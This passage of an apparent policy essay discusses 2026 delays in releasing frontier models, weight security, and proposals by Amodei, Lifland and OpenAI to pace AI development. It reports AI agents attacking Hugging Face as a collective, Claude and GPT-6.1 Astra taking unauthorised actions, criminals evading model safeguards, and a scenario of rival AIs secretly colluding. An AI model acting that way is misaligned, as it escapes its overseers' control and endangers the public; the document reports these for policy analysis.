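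The buffer has another weakness, because attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was. Epoch's researchers used Firefox's repairs in this way, as the previous section described. Selected partners can protect themselves fairly quickly, but their repairs may expose others who have not yet updated the same software.

A delay does less to prevent theft, because the weights are on the developer's computers whether or not customers can use the model. METR notes that this makes training hard to reverse, since the weights create a risk until somebody deletes them. Restricting access does stop competitors from training on the model's outputs, but it also makes the model more valuable to a foreign government, which can no longer wait a few weeks and buy something similar.

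In 2025, Acharya and Delaney had little confidence that developers could protect hidden models. Google said the security of its Gemini 2.5 model met the second of RAND's five levels, of which only the fifth would keep out the world's best attackers. That July, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Acharya and Delaney therefore want the government to help secure hidden models and to learn more about them. If a state lost one to a rival, the rival could in a day gain the whole lead that internal models have over public ones.

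### Naam's case for wide access

The technologist Ramez Naam regards concentrated power as the greatest danger from AI. In *Plural AI*, a November interview, Naam (2026) argues for many competing models, including open-weight ones, and for giving as many people as possible access to them. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He notes that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control over printing presses because they could spread evil books as well as useful ones. Martin Luther later used a press to break the Church's monopoly.

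In an earlier essay, Naam contrasts a "Plural" future with a "Singleton" future, in which the most trustworthy people happen to build one extremely powerful AI first. A singleton would be safe only if its design were perfect. In the plural world, people and AI systems would check one another, so a flaw in one model would not endanger everyone. Naam wants developers to use each other's AI to inspect their own. He considers several competing closed models much safer than one, and open-weight models an additional protection.

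Naam accepts that wide access carries risks. He expects software attacks to get worse in the near future, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders, but he thinks defence will win in the long term. He also observes that many attackers already use closed commercial models by evading their safeguards, so keeping weights secret has not stopped criminals from using AI.

Wide access would distribute power less evenly than Naam's comparison with printing suggests. A sixteenth-century printer with one press could reach a whole city, but someone who rents one copy of the leading AI cannot match a developer that runs a million copies of the same model. Giving the public the models that developers use internally would give people equally good advice and help them defend their computers, but a handful of American companies would still own most of the chips.

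Naam's hope that AI systems will check one another also assumes that they won't cooperate against people. Amodei describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. But those agents all came from one company, and Naam wants checks by systems from different developers, which may have less in common. In the scenario *AI 2027*, even rival American and Chinese systems make a secret deal, but nobody has yet tested whether rival systems strong enough to matter would do this.

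Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". The AI Futures Project expects such models, so much of its disagreement with Naam is about what AI will be able to do. They agree more about the present, since AI Futures Notes does not treat models at the level of Claude Mythos as a significant risk of global catastrophe. The difficulty for Naam is that evidence of an extinction risk might first appear in a model that nobody outside its developer had seen, or in an open-weight model whose copies nobody could withdraw.

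### Who had access during the delays of 2026

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. Four months later, the only people outside the company who could use it were a limited number of partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. With a doubling time of four months, this delay would produce a twofold gap between internal and public AI. AI Futures Notes tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

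The case for holding Mythos back was stronger than that judgement suggests. The UK's AI Security Institute found an unusually large jump in the model's ability to attack computer networks, and even AI Futures Notes predicts that a delay would reduce misuse for a few months. The choice of partners is harder to defend, since the first were all American. Foreign banks and power companies that used the same software had to wait, so a measure meant to protect everyone gave American firms a head start.

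The June export controls on Fable 5 took access away from everyone outside Anthropic. Because the company disabled the model for all its customers, American firms gained no advantage over foreign ones. AI Futures Notes says the controls may also have delayed Anthropic's own use of the model, but did not delay development. Although the government had shown it could stop sales, Anthropic's researchers could keep working on the next model.

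The government also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such a restriction leaves the developer free to use the model and lets officials decide who else can. The public then depends on both the company and the government for access. This could prevent a company from recklessly selling a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop the alliance Forethought worries about, between a company and a head of government.

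In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days, but kept its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. This left the public days behind for most work, but without the model's full abilities in cyberattack and defence, where a lag matters most to a state's security.

The summer's incidents led both companies to restrict work that customers never see. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and for several weeks suspended riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Customers could keep using the models already public, so such a pause gives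 them time to catch up.

They can catch up only if releases continue. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Halting the rollout kept a better model from the public, while the pause in training slowed work on later models. As a result, the public remained behind OpenAI, but the gap grew more slowly.

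In November Anthropic used all three policies at once. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one model while tests continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Postponing releases widens the gap between the models Anthropic can use and those the public can use, but the other two policies narrow it. Since Anthropic has not published how capable the postponed models are, outsiders cannot calculate the net effect.

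Anthropic said it postponed the releases because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. It had announced updates to its Fable and Mythos models as recently as 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Customers could turn to Google, so Anthropic bore much of the cost of its caution.

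Anthropic's delay was voluntary, so the company can end it as easily as it began it. In February it had removed from its safety policy a requirement to pause training when a model's abilities outran its safety controls, Firstpost reported. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November, though investors did not seem alarmed at first, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay.

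### Proposals to slow development itself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels of capability.

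His plan had three parts. Each leading developer would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI followed.

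Evaluators can tell outsiders how far ahead the best AI is, though they do not change who can use it. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast is an early example. However, thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who sees only some of a company's systems could miss the most capable one.

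Amodei (2026) proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. This answers the main complaint in *Beware delaying public deployment*, because the rules would no longer begin at release. He still rejects a complete pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

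Amodei also wants to limit how fast AI can build its own successors. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60–90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. At a four-month doubling time, the AI helping with research would lag the newest model by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. Anthropic has begun trying a 14-day version, which exempts safety research. The shorter wait reduces the factor to about 1.08.

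Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The table shows his median estimates, which he considers highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
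| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining attracted more attention than the 14-day wait, but in Lifland's model it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the training run that starts in January can use six more weeks of ideas. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect because it would apply to every new model, so AI research could not immediately benefit from each improvement. But this would require Anthropic to keep the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, and for now it is only an experiment.

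Lifland supports longer waits and limits on the computing power that companies may devote to AI research. He doubts that even a well-designed American slowdown would be enough, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and the United States is not that far ahead of China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but no faster than necessary to stay ahead.

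On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. For the first, they would be tested on whether they could still monitor their models.

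OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that scores are difficult to compare between companies and don't capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore make its AI much more useful without crossing a threshold. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and that OpenAI does not explain who would enforce the limits.

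A limit on superintelligence would protect the power of governments better than that of workers. Officials could still understand the advice they received, and a government could more easily notice if its AI was working against it. But an AI only slightly better and cheaper than people could replace workers in most jobs, so their negotiating power could vanish well before any developer reached OpenAI's higher thresholds.

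### Would a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

Altman and Amodei run two of the leading companies, and both want rules that would apply to their competitors. OpenAI argues that common standards would let a company be careful without falling behind, and that competition protects against concentrated power. Amodei wrote in September that developers could gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The prospect of keeping both reassures American companies and politicians, but everyone else has reason to fear it.

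The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that only companies with many lawyers could afford to comply with such rules, so the leading companies would write them and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei explains how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off. The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that whoever won AI would win.

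Arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose a leader's AI has a capability of 100 and a follower's has 50, and both double every four months, so the follower is four months behind. If both slow to a doubling every eight months, the leader remains twice as capable, but the follower is now eight months behind. If only the leader slows down, both reach 200 after eight months. A joint slowdown therefore keeps the follower from catching up while the leader is being careful.

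But without an agreement, the leader might not stay just twice as capable as the follower. If automated research let the leader double its capability every two months while the follower still needed four, then after eight months the leader would be at 1,600 and the follower at 200, a ratio of 8. Compared with that, a joint slowdown would help the follower. The objection is therefore strongest while followers can copy quickly, as they do now, and weakest if a lead starts to speed up the leader's own research. People outside the AI industry could benefit in either case. With a four-month delay before release, slowing the doubling time from four months to eight would cut the ratio between the capabilities of internal and public models from 2 to 1.4, even if the same companies stayed in front.

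Amodei's full plan would not slow everyone equally. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports limits on China's access to advanced chips and measures to stop unauthorised training on American models' outputs. These would slow copying while the leaders slowed their own research. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules. China would have little reason to join a slowdown that kept it permanently in second place, and without China the United States could slow only as far as its lead allowed.

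The 60–90-day wait could spread power if it restricted AI research but not sales. The public would then get each new model two or three months before its developer could use it to build the next one, as AI Futures Notes recommends. Other companies would have to obey the same wait, or they could use the model to speed up their own research before the developer could. If a regulator also delayed release until it was satisfied that criminals could not misuse the model, the developer would still lose its head start, but the public would have to wait for the regulator's approval.
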